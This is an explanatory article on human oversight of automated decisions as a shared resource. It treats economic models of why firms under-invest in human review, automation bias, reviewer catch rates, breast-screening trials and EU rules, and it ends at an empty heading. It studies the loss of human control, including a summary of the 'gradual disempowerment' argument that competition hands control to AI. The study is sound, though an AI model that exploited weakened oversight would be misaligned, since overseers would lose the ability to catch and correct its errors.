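# Human oversight as a public good, and how private automation decisions erode it

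## What oversight capacity is and in what sense it is shared

Human oversight of automated decisions means that people check what a machine decides or produces, and can notice errors and have them corrected. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, define it as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and requires organizations that deploy those systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, point out that the Act does not specify how those people keep their competence once software does the routine work.

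Oversight capacity consists of the skilled people, shared knowledge, institutions and independent checks that make oversight possible. Much of it lies outside any single organization. A firm or agency that replaces human judgment with automated decisions may therefore reduce the capacity available to others, though this claim, while plausible, is far from settled.

Suppose a mortgage lender replaces the forty people who review its loan applications with a scoring model. The lender saves their salaries and bears some of the risk, since it loses money on any bad loans it keeps. Other losses fall on parties it did not consult and does not compensate. A rival that used to fill its senior posts with people trained at the lender will find fewer of them in a few years. The banking regulator recruits examiners from the same trade, and its examiners can no longer ask a reviewer why a doubtful loan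 was approved. A pension fund that buys the lender's loans loses a check independent of the model, such as a reviewer who notices that three unrelated applicants gave the same employer's telephone number.

The lender may still have decided correctly. Its reviewers may have caught very little, or turned away good applicants. Borrowers are outsiders too, and they gain if loans become faster and cheaper. The rival may even benefit at first, because forty experienced people are now looking for work.

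### The four parts

*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a 2026 paper on AI companies that automate their own research, distinguishes oversight capacity from the checking that actually takes place. It describes an "oversight gap" that widens when capacity falls, when a company achieves less oversight than before, or when its work requires more of it. A firm can employ capable reviewers and ignore them. Even if an industry keeps all its reviewers, it can fall behind when automated output grows faster than they can read it.

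Skilled people are the most visible part of capacity. Gan and Gan study a narrow version, verification capacity, which they define as the ability to detect a specified error without the usual automated checker. They treat it as a stock, so next year's capacity is what survives of this year's plus any practice and training that have become effective in the meantime. Because training takes time, an organization has to hold a reserve. If a tenth of the skill fades each period and new training becomes effective after four periods, an organization that always needs one unit must start with 1.372 units, because three rounds of loss reduce that to one (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 1.372). Some regulators already write rules on this basis. An American reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active license, and an airline pilot needs three takeoffs and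 landings in the aircraft type within the preceding 90 days.

Reviewers learn from and add to common knowledge, which here simply means knowledge that people share. In lending, it includes the usual signs of a forged payslip, the record of which loans failed and why, and the textbooks and case files that newcomers study.

Oversight capacity also includes institutions that can intervene, because knowing that a decision is wrong does not correct it. Courts, auditors, complaints bodies and supervisors (public authorities that oversee an industry's firms, also called regulators) can order a correction or halt a practice. Inside a firm, the equivalent is a checkpoint, where someone can stop an error before it passes on. These institutions depend on the same people as firms do. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* observes that the EU's AI Office must draw much of its expertise from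 the organizations it regulates.

The last part is how independent the checks are of each other, which a headcount doesn't measure. Suppose two reviewers each miss one bad loan in ten. If their misses are unrelated, about one bad loan in a hundred gets past both. If they miss the same loans, because they trained on the same cases or rely on the same software, the second reviewer adds nothing and one in ten still gets through.

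### Which parts are a commons

Economists sort goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others and whether a supplier can exclude people who do not pay. A sandwich is a private good because eating it uses it up and the shop can refuse to hand it over. National defense is a public good because one resident's protection takes nothing from another's and nobody can easily exclude a resident from it. A club good, such as a subscription database, does not run down with use (short of crowding), but its owner can exclude people. Acheson (2011), in *Ostrom for anthropologists*, an account of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's work, defines a common-pool resource as one where each person's use leaves less for others and excluding people is difficult. Fisheries and rangeland are standard examples.

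An externality is an effect of a decision on people who had no part in it and who are neither compensated nor charged for it. A harmful externality is called an external cost. Because an externality is an effect rather than a type of good, private goods can have externalities too, which matters for the classification below.

The word "commons" suits some parts of oversight capacity much better than others.

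| Part | Does use leave less for others? | Can a supplier exclude others? | Closest type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled people | Yes | Yes, by contract | Private good whose training has spillovers |
| Common knowledge | No | Only through secrecy or a paywall | Public good, sometimes a club good |
| Institutions that can intervene | Partly, since staff time is limited | Rarely | Public good that suffers from crowding |
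| Independence of checks | No | No | Property of the whole system |

An expert's time is an ordinary private good. A reviewer cannot spend the same hour on two lenders' files, and any lender willing to pay the wage can hire that reviewer. The spillover comes from training, because people take their skills with them when they change jobs. Trainees may limit this spillover by accepting lower pay while they learn, since they can earn more later. Much of the gain from training then goes to them rather than to others. They have less reason to accept lower pay to learn to catch errors that hurt outsiders, because employers have little reason to pay extra for that skill.

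Common knowledge comes closest to a true public good, since any number of reviewers can learn the signs of a forged payslip without using them up. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) argue in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* that most of what one person adds to such knowledge is an externality, because the knowledge spreads. Acheson notes that Ostrom's own interest later widened to intellectual resources, so there is precedent for speaking of a knowledge commons. Unlike a fishery, which is ruined by overuse, a stock of knowledge runs down when people stop adding to it and stop learning it, so limits on use, the usual remedy for overfishing, would not help.

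Institutions are a mixed case. A good banking regulator provides stability that benefits every depositor, including those who contribute nothing. But its examiners are scarce, and the time they spend at one bank is unavailable to the others, so the common-pool model fits their time fairly well. If ten lenders automate in the same year and each then needs closer inspection, they all draw on the same small staff.

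Independence is harder to classify because it exists only in the relation between checks, so no single firm can accumulate it. When a lender adopts the same scoring model as its competitors, errors across the industry become more alike, but the lender's own accounts may not show this. The benefit of independence resembles a public good, but it is an unintended by-product of many firms choosing separately how to make decisions.

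Any of these labels can change. *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods* (2022) stresses that rivalry and exclusion are matters of degree and depend on current technology and institutions. A record of failed loans is a public good if a regulator publishes it, a club good if a credit bureau sells access, and a trade secret if the lender keeps it confidential.

### Why a reviewer in place may not be capacity

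A firm that automates often keeps some people on to watch the system. Two long-standing ideas from research on automation explain why less oversight capacity may remain than their presence suggests.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examined industrial plants where automatic controls ran the process and a human operator stood by to take over if something went wrong. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate the routine work and leave them the tasks the designers could not automate, which tend to be the hard ones. Operators who mostly watch lose skill and find it harder to recall their knowledge of the plant, yet they have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. Even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. And if a company installed the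 computer because human judgment was not good enough, the person who must judge the computer's decisions has, in Bainbridge's words, "an impossible task". Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of the day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. The most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, might need the greatest investment in training.

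The problem of sudden takeover is milder in office work, because a loan file can wait on a desk while an unstable reactor can't, but the loss of practice is no milder. Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own, and conclude that overseeing them degrades the overseer. They base their position paper on other people's studies and describe some of that evidence as early.

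Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, can affect people whose skills are intact. It leads to errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, when they follow wrong advice despite evidence against it. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for NASA, measured both in an experiment with 80 students at a simulated flight task. One group had an aid that prompted them about events on their instruments. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could fail and that the instruments were always right. On six of the hundred events the aid gave no prompt, and the aided students missed an average of 2.44 of them, against 0.18 for students without an aid. On six others the aid gave a wrong instruction, and the aided students followed it 3.92 times on average. Yet they gave more correct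 responses overall, 88.67 against 83.68. A firm that looks at total accuracy would reasonably keep the aid, but someone outside the firm who counts on the human to catch what the aid misses would be worse off.

Newer tools have not eliminated the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour AI course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o advice that contained deliberate errors in three of six cases, and they scored 14 percentage points lower than colleagues with error-free advice. Some of that gap may come from lacking correct advice rather than from trusting wrong advice, since no group worked without AI. People also reject advice they should accept. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from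 the US Military Academy with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed incorrect advice, though the experiment did not test errors of omission. The size of the bias seems to depend heavily on the setting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

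### Where the shared-resource framing comes from

The worry about operators concerned one plant at a time. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument about whole societies. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems cannot run without human labor and thought. That dependence gives people influence even when they are not trying to use it. For example, a government that needs officials and soldiers has to consider that they might refuse an order. In the paper's account, replacing people with AI weakens both sources of influence. Competition is enough to cause this without any AI system seizing power, because companies that keep strict human oversight lose ground to those that hand over control. Firms and workers also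 stop investing in human skill at a task once they expect machines to take it over, which Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment".

Their conclusion, a permanent loss of human influence and possibly extinction, goes far beyond what a shortage of loan reviewers could support. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, finds that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The narrower claim about oversight capacity does not need that assumption. A lender can replace its reviewers with existing software, and doing so affects the rival, the regulator and the pension fund whether or not the software improves.

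In 2026, economists restated the narrower claim in economic terms. Acemoglu and colleagues modeled the decline of collective knowledge, while Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, described the knowledge needed to verify AI output as a public good that markets undersupply. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) introduced the word "commons" in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*. They accept that the externality is credible but not that collapse must follow. They think the outcome depends on how sharply people reduce their own effort once a machine supplies the answer, which Acemoglu and colleagues did not estimate.

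## Why a firm may cut human review more than society would want

When the mortgage lender in the earlier example replaces its reviewers with a scoring model, it saves an amount c. Its own expected losses rise by a, and everyone else's rise by b, net of anything outsiders gain. The lender gains if c > a, but society as a whole gains only if c > a + b. If c is between a and a + b, the lender drops a review that was worth keeping for society as a whole.

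If c = 10, a = 4 and b = 9, in any unit of money, the lender gains 6, others lose 9, and society is 3 worse off. This can happen even when nobody at the lender is careless or mistaken about the risk.

Dropping review can benefit society even when it harms outsiders. If b were 5, outsiders would still lose, but society would be 1 better off. And b can be negative, because borrowers gain from faster and cheaper loans. With c = 3, a = 4 and b = −2, the lender keeps its reviewers although society would gain 1 from letting them go. The salaries counted in c are a saving to society only if the reviewers find other work of similar value. If the forty reviewers spend a year unemployed, society saves less that year than the lender does.

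### What counts as a cost to others

Only some of a firm's effects on outsiders belong in b. When forty experienced reviewers lose their jobs at once, the going wage for reviewers may fall, and a rival that is hiring gains what the reviewers lose. Years later, if experienced reviewers have become scarce, the rival may have to pay $90,000 for someone who would once have cost $75,000, and the extra $15,000 goes to the person it hires. Economists call effects that work through prices pecuniary externalities. In a competitive market that works well, they move money from one person to another with no overall loss. They can do damage where markets are incomplete, for example if young people cannot borrow to pay for training that the higher wage would repay.

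Other effects leave nobody better off. Default and foreclosure use up money and time that no one gets back. A bank examiner who cannot find out why a lender approved a doubtful loan does a worse job. If no reviewer notices a new type of forged payslip, other lenders lose the chance to learn about it. These are the losses that b should measure. The rival's later trouble in hiring is mostly a price effect. It is a real loss only to the extent that the lender's training produced benefits that nobody paid for. Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) model a different externality of automation, which works through consumer demand and would exist even if human review caught nothing.

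### Losses that build up over time

A gradual loss of experience is harder to see than a one-off loss such as a bad loan, because each year's decline is small and later firms bear much of it. Catalini and colleagues, like Gan and Gan, treat skill as a stock that fades without practice. In their model, the stock settles at yearly practice divided by the rate at which skill fades.

Suppose an industry's reviewers add 1 unit of practice a year to a stock that fades by a tenth each year, which gives a steady level of 10. If firms then automate half the work, the stock falls slowly toward 5, reaching about 9.5 after one year, 8.0 after five and 6.8 after ten. A measurement after the first year would show a loss of only 5 percent, although the stock will eventually fall by half. The lender will take account of the part of this decline that it expects to suffer itself. It has no such reason to consider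 the firms that will want reviewers in ten years' time, including some that do not exist yet.

Maintaining people's skills may also cost a firm more as its AI improves, because a better AI gives them fewer failures to learn from. *The Institutional Window* (2026), a paper on keeping people able to take over from AI, derives the share of cases that people must handle themselves to keep their skill constant. The share is γ/(φπ + γ), where π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how fast people learn from its failures and γ is how fast unused skill fades. If φ and γ are equal, people must handle 67 percent of cases when the AI fails half the time, 91 percent when it fails one time in ten, and 99 percent when it fails one time in a hundred. In the paper's extreme case, a radiology department's doctors would have to read more than nine scans in ten without decisive help from the AI, which would remove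 most of the reason for buying it.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that people learn only when the AI is wrong. The paper relaxes this assumption and finds that the pattern still holds unless people learn as much from checking a correct answer as from diagnosing a failure. But the pattern can be very weak. If people learn half as much from checking a correct answer, the required share under the same formula is about 65 percent for an AI that fails one time in ten and 66 percent for one that fails one time in a hundred. The cost of keeping people in practice would then be high but would hardly rise as the AI got better.

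### From cheap automation to unchecked output

The lender's choice is one decision by one firm. Catalini and colleagues build a similar choice into a model of the whole economy.

In the model, tasks are numbered from 0 to 1, from the easiest to automate to the hardest. Automating task i costs i/K, where K is computing power combined with the knowledge that software can draw on. Firms automate a task when this cost falls below the wage, w. As K grows, the share of tasks worth automating rises to 100%.

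Checking a task costs wt/S, where S is the stock of human experience and t is the time it takes to learn the true outcome, which is milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture capital investment. A long delay counts as a cost because the person who approved the work remains answerable for it. A firm checks a task only if the cost is within its verification budget, the most it will pay for safety on that task. Computing power, K, is not in the cost formula, so adding more makes automation cheaper while the cost of checking stays the same, or rises if human experience is fading.

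The paper calls the share of tasks worth automating minus the share that people can affordably check the "measurability gap". This is only a rough gauge, as the paper acknowledges, because tasks that are easy to check but hard to automate can hide a large amount of unchecked work. What matters more is the verifiable share, s, the part of automated work that people can affordably check. The externality is then

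X = (1 − τ)(1 − s)L

where L is the amount of automated labor and τ, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the systems do what people intended.

As an invented example, suppose half of all tasks are worth automating and people can check four-fifths of that work. With L = 100 and τ = 0.9, the externality is 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 = 2. Computing power then doubles, so every task becomes worth automating and L rises to 200. People can still check the same tasks as before, but these now make up two-fifths of the automated work. The externality is now 0.1 × 0.6 × 200 = 12, six times as large.

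Each firm in the model weighs its spending on checking against the part of X that it bears through liability, insurance premiums or lost reputation. That part corresponds to the lender's a, and the rest of X corresponds to b. If firms bear none of X, they cut their spending on checking to the minimum.

These formulas do imply that firms automate everything once they have enough computing power, that the verifiable share can never exceed the share of tasks people can afford to check, and that firms facing more liability check more. But much of the pessimism comes from assumptions. The core model takes the growth of computing power, the wage and the verification budget as given, and the formula for X is a definition. The model also assumes that people practice less as automation spreads, and that systems drift from what people intended as the measurability gap widens.

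Two further assumptions are the most open to challenge. The model counts only checked work as productive, so a sound loan decision that nobody checked adds nothing to output. This is hard to accept for a lender whose scoring model is nearly always right. The model also lets firms use AI to check AI, at a cost that falls toward zero as computing power grows, which would close the measured gap. Catalini and colleagues avoid that result by assuming a large penalty for errors that the system and its checker share. They estimate none of these quantities from data, and they leave the full formal treatment of their extensions, including the firm's choice of budget, to a later version. Their working paper therefore gives a coherent account of how firms could come to check too little, without estimating the size of the shortfall.

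### Paying people to stay careful

A firm that wants careful review may also struggle to get it. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that motivating reviewers gets more expensive as AI becomes more reliable. They named this the human-AI contracting paradox in a 2025 paper. A manager cannot easily see how carefully a reviewer is working, so the firm pays for results. When the AI is rarely wrong, a reviewer who approves everything gets almost the same results as a careful one.

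Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. In its simplest form, the AI is wrong with probability p, and a reviewer who puts in effort e, between 0 and 1, catches a wrong answer with probability e. The effort costs the reviewer e²/2. If the firm pays a bonus R for each correct file, the reviewer's expected pay rises with effort at the rate Rp and the cost of effort rises at the rate e, so the reviewer stops where Rp = e. To get effort e, the firm must therefore pay a bonus of R = e/p. The table applies this to an effort of 0.8, assuming that each uncaught error costs the firm 1,000.

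| AI error rate | Bonus needed per correct file | Losses prevented per file | Cost of the reviewer's effort per file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 80 | 0.32 |
| 1% | 80 | 8 | 0.32 |
| 0.1% | 800 | 0.80 | 0.32 |

At an error rate of 1 percent, the firm would pay about 80 to prevent losses of 8, so it gives up on careful review. Yet even at 0.1 percent, the review is worth more than the effort it takes. Most of the bonus is a transfer to the reviewer, which the firm counts as a cost and society does not. The firm can therefore drop a worthwhile review even when b is zero. This problem is between employer and employee, and any harm to outsiders adds to it.

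The result depends on the model's assumption that pay never falls below zero, which means the firm cannot fine reviewers. It also holds for more elaborate bonuses, including those based on random spot checks and comparisons between reviewers, although the minimum payment that Yin and colleagues can prove for them rises much more slowly.

Yin and colleagues propose that the firm plant wrong answers in a small share of files and pay the reviewer a bonus for each one caught. If it plants errors in 5 percent of files and pays 16 per catch, the reviewer again chooses an effort of 0.8, however reliable the AI is, and the bonuses average 0.64 per file. The firm also has to pay to make the planted errors, which must look like real ones. Yin and colleagues tried the scheme on survey and protein data, but with simulated reviewers who behave as the formula assumes, so its effect on real reviewers is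 untested. If it works, firms could respond to the paradox by changing how they pay reviewers, so the paradox would be only a weak reason to expect review to disappear.

Firms may also respond by automating less. Knowledge at Wharton lists three possible responses: limiting or delaying advanced AI, relying on it entirely and accepting some failures, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Only full reliance removes the reviewers, though removing them from some cases can be the right decision. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people reduced their effort when the AI's prediction was confident. The best policy in their study automated the confident cases and gave people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. A lender that did the same would cut much of its review with little loss of accuracy, but its reviewers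 would get less practice on ordinary files.

### When the firm has reason enough to keep its reviewers

In the opening example, the lender bears 4 of the 13 units of expected harm, or 31 percent. If the law made it pay for all 13, it would keep its reviewers, because 13 is more than the 10 it saves by cutting them. Making it pay for any share above 10/13, about 77 percent, would also be enough.

Liability works less well when the harm is rare and large. Suppose the 13 units of expected harm come from a 1 percent chance of losing 1,300, and the lender would be bankrupt after paying 500. Its expected liability is then at most 5, so it drops review. A fully liable lender will also drop review if it thinks its model causes half as much harm as it does, because it then expects to lose only 6.5. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* studies how to divide liability between an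 AI's maker and a user who may overestimate the AI's accuracy. Obidzinski and Oytana (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules*, look for the best division when a human operator must sometimes step in. Both papers treat the problem as one of sharing liability, because the harm depends on both the maker's investment and the user's attention.

Courts also need a harm they can trace. A pension fund can point to a failed loan, but nobody can sue the lender because an industry has fewer experienced reviewers than it might have had. Nor can anyone sue a firm for failing to produce what Catalini and colleagues describe as the shared benefits of checking, such as precedents, tools and safety knowledge that other firms can use. Liability for damage therefore doesn't reward a firm for the benefits its competitors get from its reviews.

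Contracts can substitute for liability when the people at risk are few and know they are at risk. The lender gains 6 by dropping review. If the pension fund alone stands to lose 7, it can offer the lender 6.5 to keep its reviewers, and both are better off. If three parties stand to lose 3 each, none of them will pay enough alone, and each would prefer the other two to pay. The fund also has to know that the lender's reviewers are actually reading the files. Reputation has the same weakness, since a firm's reputation suffers only from failures that people can see and trace to the firm.

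A firm can also be so large that most of the harm falls on itself. A lender that keeps its loans and employs nearly all the reviewers in its region has good reason to maintain their skills. In the example, though, a lender would keep review only if it bore more than 77 percent of the harm. Two lenders that split the harm equally would each bear 6.5 and drop review. Few industries are concentrated enough to meet that threshold, and a dominant firm creates other problems.

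Finally, customers may pay for checked work. Catalini and colleagues expect this to become a major source of profit because firms will compete on results they can guarantee as automated output gets cheap. They expect established companies in finance and healthcare to have an advantage because they hold long records of past failures. Customers' willingness to pay for checking closes the gap between the firm's interest and society's for harm that customers suffer, provided they can tell careful firms from careless ones or pay someone else to do so. It does little for people who aren't customers. It also gives the firm a reason to keep its failure records secret, and Catalini and colleagues warn that other firms will then repeat mistakes one firm has already found.

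## How much human reviewers actually catch

In the earlier example, the mortgage lender's decision to drop review caused 13 units of expected harm, 4 to the lender and 9 to others. Those figures are correct only if the forty reviewers would have prevented that much harm had they stayed. If they caught nothing, letting them go would not directly harm outsiders, however bad the scoring model was. The lender might still lose people whose skills a rival or a bank examiner could have used, but reviewers who catch nothing are unlikely to have much skill to pass on.

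### Four steps to a corrected error

To correct an error, a reviewer has to look at the file, know enough to spot what is wrong, be willing to object, and have the power to change the outcome. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists similar conditions, as does *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh's study of scientists who test AI agents in a biology laboratory.

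Suppose the lender's model gets 50 of every 1,000 files wrong. Reviewers look properly at 70 percent of those 50, recognize the error in 60 percent of the files they look at, object to 70 percent of the errors they recognize, and succeed in 80 percent of their objections. They catch about 12 of the 50 errors, or 24 percent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8), although they do moderately well at every step. Training that raised the recognition rate from 60 to 90 percent would raise the catch rate only to 35 percent.

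Reviewers also overturn correct decisions. If they do this to 2 percent of the 950 correct files, they introduce 19 errors while fixing 12. The review is still worthwhile if fixing an error is worth more than 1.6 times what introducing one costs, which is plausible when a default costs far more than a lost customer. But if a better model makes only 5 errors per 1,000 files, the same reviewers fix about one error and introduce 20, so fixing an error has to be worth about 17 times what introducing one costs.

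### Where reviewers fail

Reviewers often don't check the automated decisions they are responsible for. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and sent debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review, partly because performance targets rewarded volume.

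Reviewers may also look less carefully where the AI has flagged nothing. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers. Their median detection rate for cancers the AI had missed was 71 percent without AI and 39 percent with it. The study was small, and its test set deliberately contained an unusual number of errors.

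Even careful reviewers may miss a machine's errors if they trust its judgment more than their own. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers classified 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Among the most experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. But 12 of the 40 test suggestions were wrong, a far higher share than in systems that hospitals use, and the answers did not affect any patient's care. Sánchez therefore treats the experiment as evidence that radiologists can be swayed by wrong suggestions, but not as an estimate of how often this happens in routine screening.

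*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a much lower figure for pathology experts, who abandoned a correct judgment for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7 percent. In 29 others, they corrected a mistake after seeing the advice. The 560 assessments include cases where the AI was right, so the 7 percent is not directly comparable with the mammography results.

Some errors can't be detected from a single patient's file. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospitalizations, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 percent of its alerts were false. An auditor with all the records could have measured the model's accuracy, but as Sánchez points out, clinicians see alerts one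 patient at a time and cannot judge a system's accuracy across a population.

Reviewers who spot an error may have good reasons not to correct it. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. The EDPS also describes an experiment on hiring and lending decisions by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, with 1,400 professionals. Participants were no more likely to follow recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias than from one that wasn't, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. If that holds generally, reviewers employed by a firm will be better at catching errors that harm the firm than errors that harm other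 people. The lender's reviewers would then reduce its own losses more than those of outsiders, so the external cost of removing them would be smaller than their overall catch rate suggests.

Finally, an objection has no effect unless someone can act on it. In 2020 the English exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that gave about 40 percent of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

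Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask. The policies can make flawed systems look legitimate and let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm. On this view, nominal review can be worse than none because it gives everyone else a reason to stop worrying. Green would instead require agencies to show evidence that an algorithm is appropriate and that any proposed human oversight works, and to submit that evidence to public review before adopting the system.

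### Adding a person to a better model

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. Most used older and simpler systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, did the same for generative AI with 420 papers, nearly all of them new. The table gives the average differences in performance, in standard deviations.

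| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI against person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The second row matters more for a firm deciding whether to keep its reviewers, since the firm already has the model. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that the 2024 result depended on who was better at the task. People and AI together beat people alone by 0.46 where people were better, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better. In one trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors scored 76 percent on diagnostic cases with access to GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

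These averages shouldn't settle the question for any particular firm. Results varied enormously between experiments, and only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the 2026 analysis included the AI working alone. For that analysis, AI agents also found the papers and extracted the data, with only small human audits. The 2024 losses came from decision tasks, while people and AI together did better at creating content. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect. Most of the experiments also gave people AI advice on a task, which is not quite the same as asking them to find errors in finished decisions. An average score can also hide a reviewer's main contribution if that contribution is catching a few very costly mistakes.

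The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyzed the 74 studies behind the 2024 figures and found that most did not tell participants how their decisions had turned out. In studies that provided both this feedback and explanations from the AI, people and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone. Explanations without feedback were associated with worse results. The evidence on feedback is tentative. Mortgage reviewers eventually get feedback, but a loan may take years to fail.

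### What reviewers can add

Reviewers are most useful when they have information the model lacks. Much of this is soft information, which people gain by judgment and standard data fields do not record. For example, a reviewer might notice that three unrelated applicants gave the same employer's telephone number. Green acknowledges that staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who used an algorithm to help screen reports of child neglect and abuse, overrode many of its errors.

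People may also be more willing to correct a machine than a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers who followed an AI first reader with those who followed a human. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the mistake was the AI's. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI first, at 80.8 percent against 85.0 percent, because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen setting.

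### Mammography with fewer human readings

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Swedish breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this standard or screening with AI. The AI decided whether one or two radiologists would read each examination and helped them detect cancers. It sent about 90 percent of examinations to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, and radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent.

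Screening with AI support found 80.5 percent of cancers, against 73.8 percent without it. The remaining cancers were found between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening. In both groups, 98.5 percent of women without cancer were correctly cleared. Automation removed a human check from most examinations and served patients better, so the external effect on them was probably positive.

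In the trial, double reading without AI, in which two specialists examine the same images, missed about a quarter of cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports a similar figure for Germany, where double reading missed about 30 percent.

The radiologists who remained also had the AI's help, so the trial cannot separate the effect of that help from the effect of having one fewer radiologist. Cancers between screenings fell from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000 women, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial did not measure deaths, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm. It also kept at least one radiologist on every examination, so it did not test AI alone.

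Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, tested removing the last human reader. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and AI alone found 0.98 times as many. Both results met the study's standard for being no worse than two radiologists. But replacing the second radiologist with AI sent 38 percent more cases to arbitration, which offset some of the human work saved.

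### What the law and regulators ask for

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has given people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. A lender can still make such decisions if the applicant consents or the contract requires it, but it must let the applicant ask for human intervention and contest the decision. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score, so an employee's signature at the end may not be enough to avoid Article 22. The European Data Protection Supervisor similarly says that a decision is in effect automated if people accept an output mainly because a machine produced it.

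Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, including those that score individuals' credit. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. As passed in 2024, the Act applied these requirements to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring.

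Article 14 directly addresses knowledge and power and at least recognizes the problem of misplaced trust, but it sets no minimum catch rate. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) observes that American policymakers also treat human review as the default safeguard for AI in government. Margondai and colleagues argue that regulators should set performance standards for the person and machine together, such as the share of planted errors they detect. A firm that had to report that share would at least know what it was giving up when it cut review.

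Financial regulators have begun to consider using AI to help oversee AI. In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, published a consultation titled *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. It sets out 12 non-binding practices that firms can choose from. The options for human oversight range from a person approving every decision to a switch that shuts the system down. One option, "AI-in-the-loop", uses AI to monitor performance and raise alerts while people stay in control, and the FSB expects that firms may need it as they run more AI systems. AI could do most of the active monitoring, but firms and individuals would remain accountable. The FSB also suggests that firms investigate reviewers who consistently approve whatever an AI agent recommends.

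### Whether AI can do the checking

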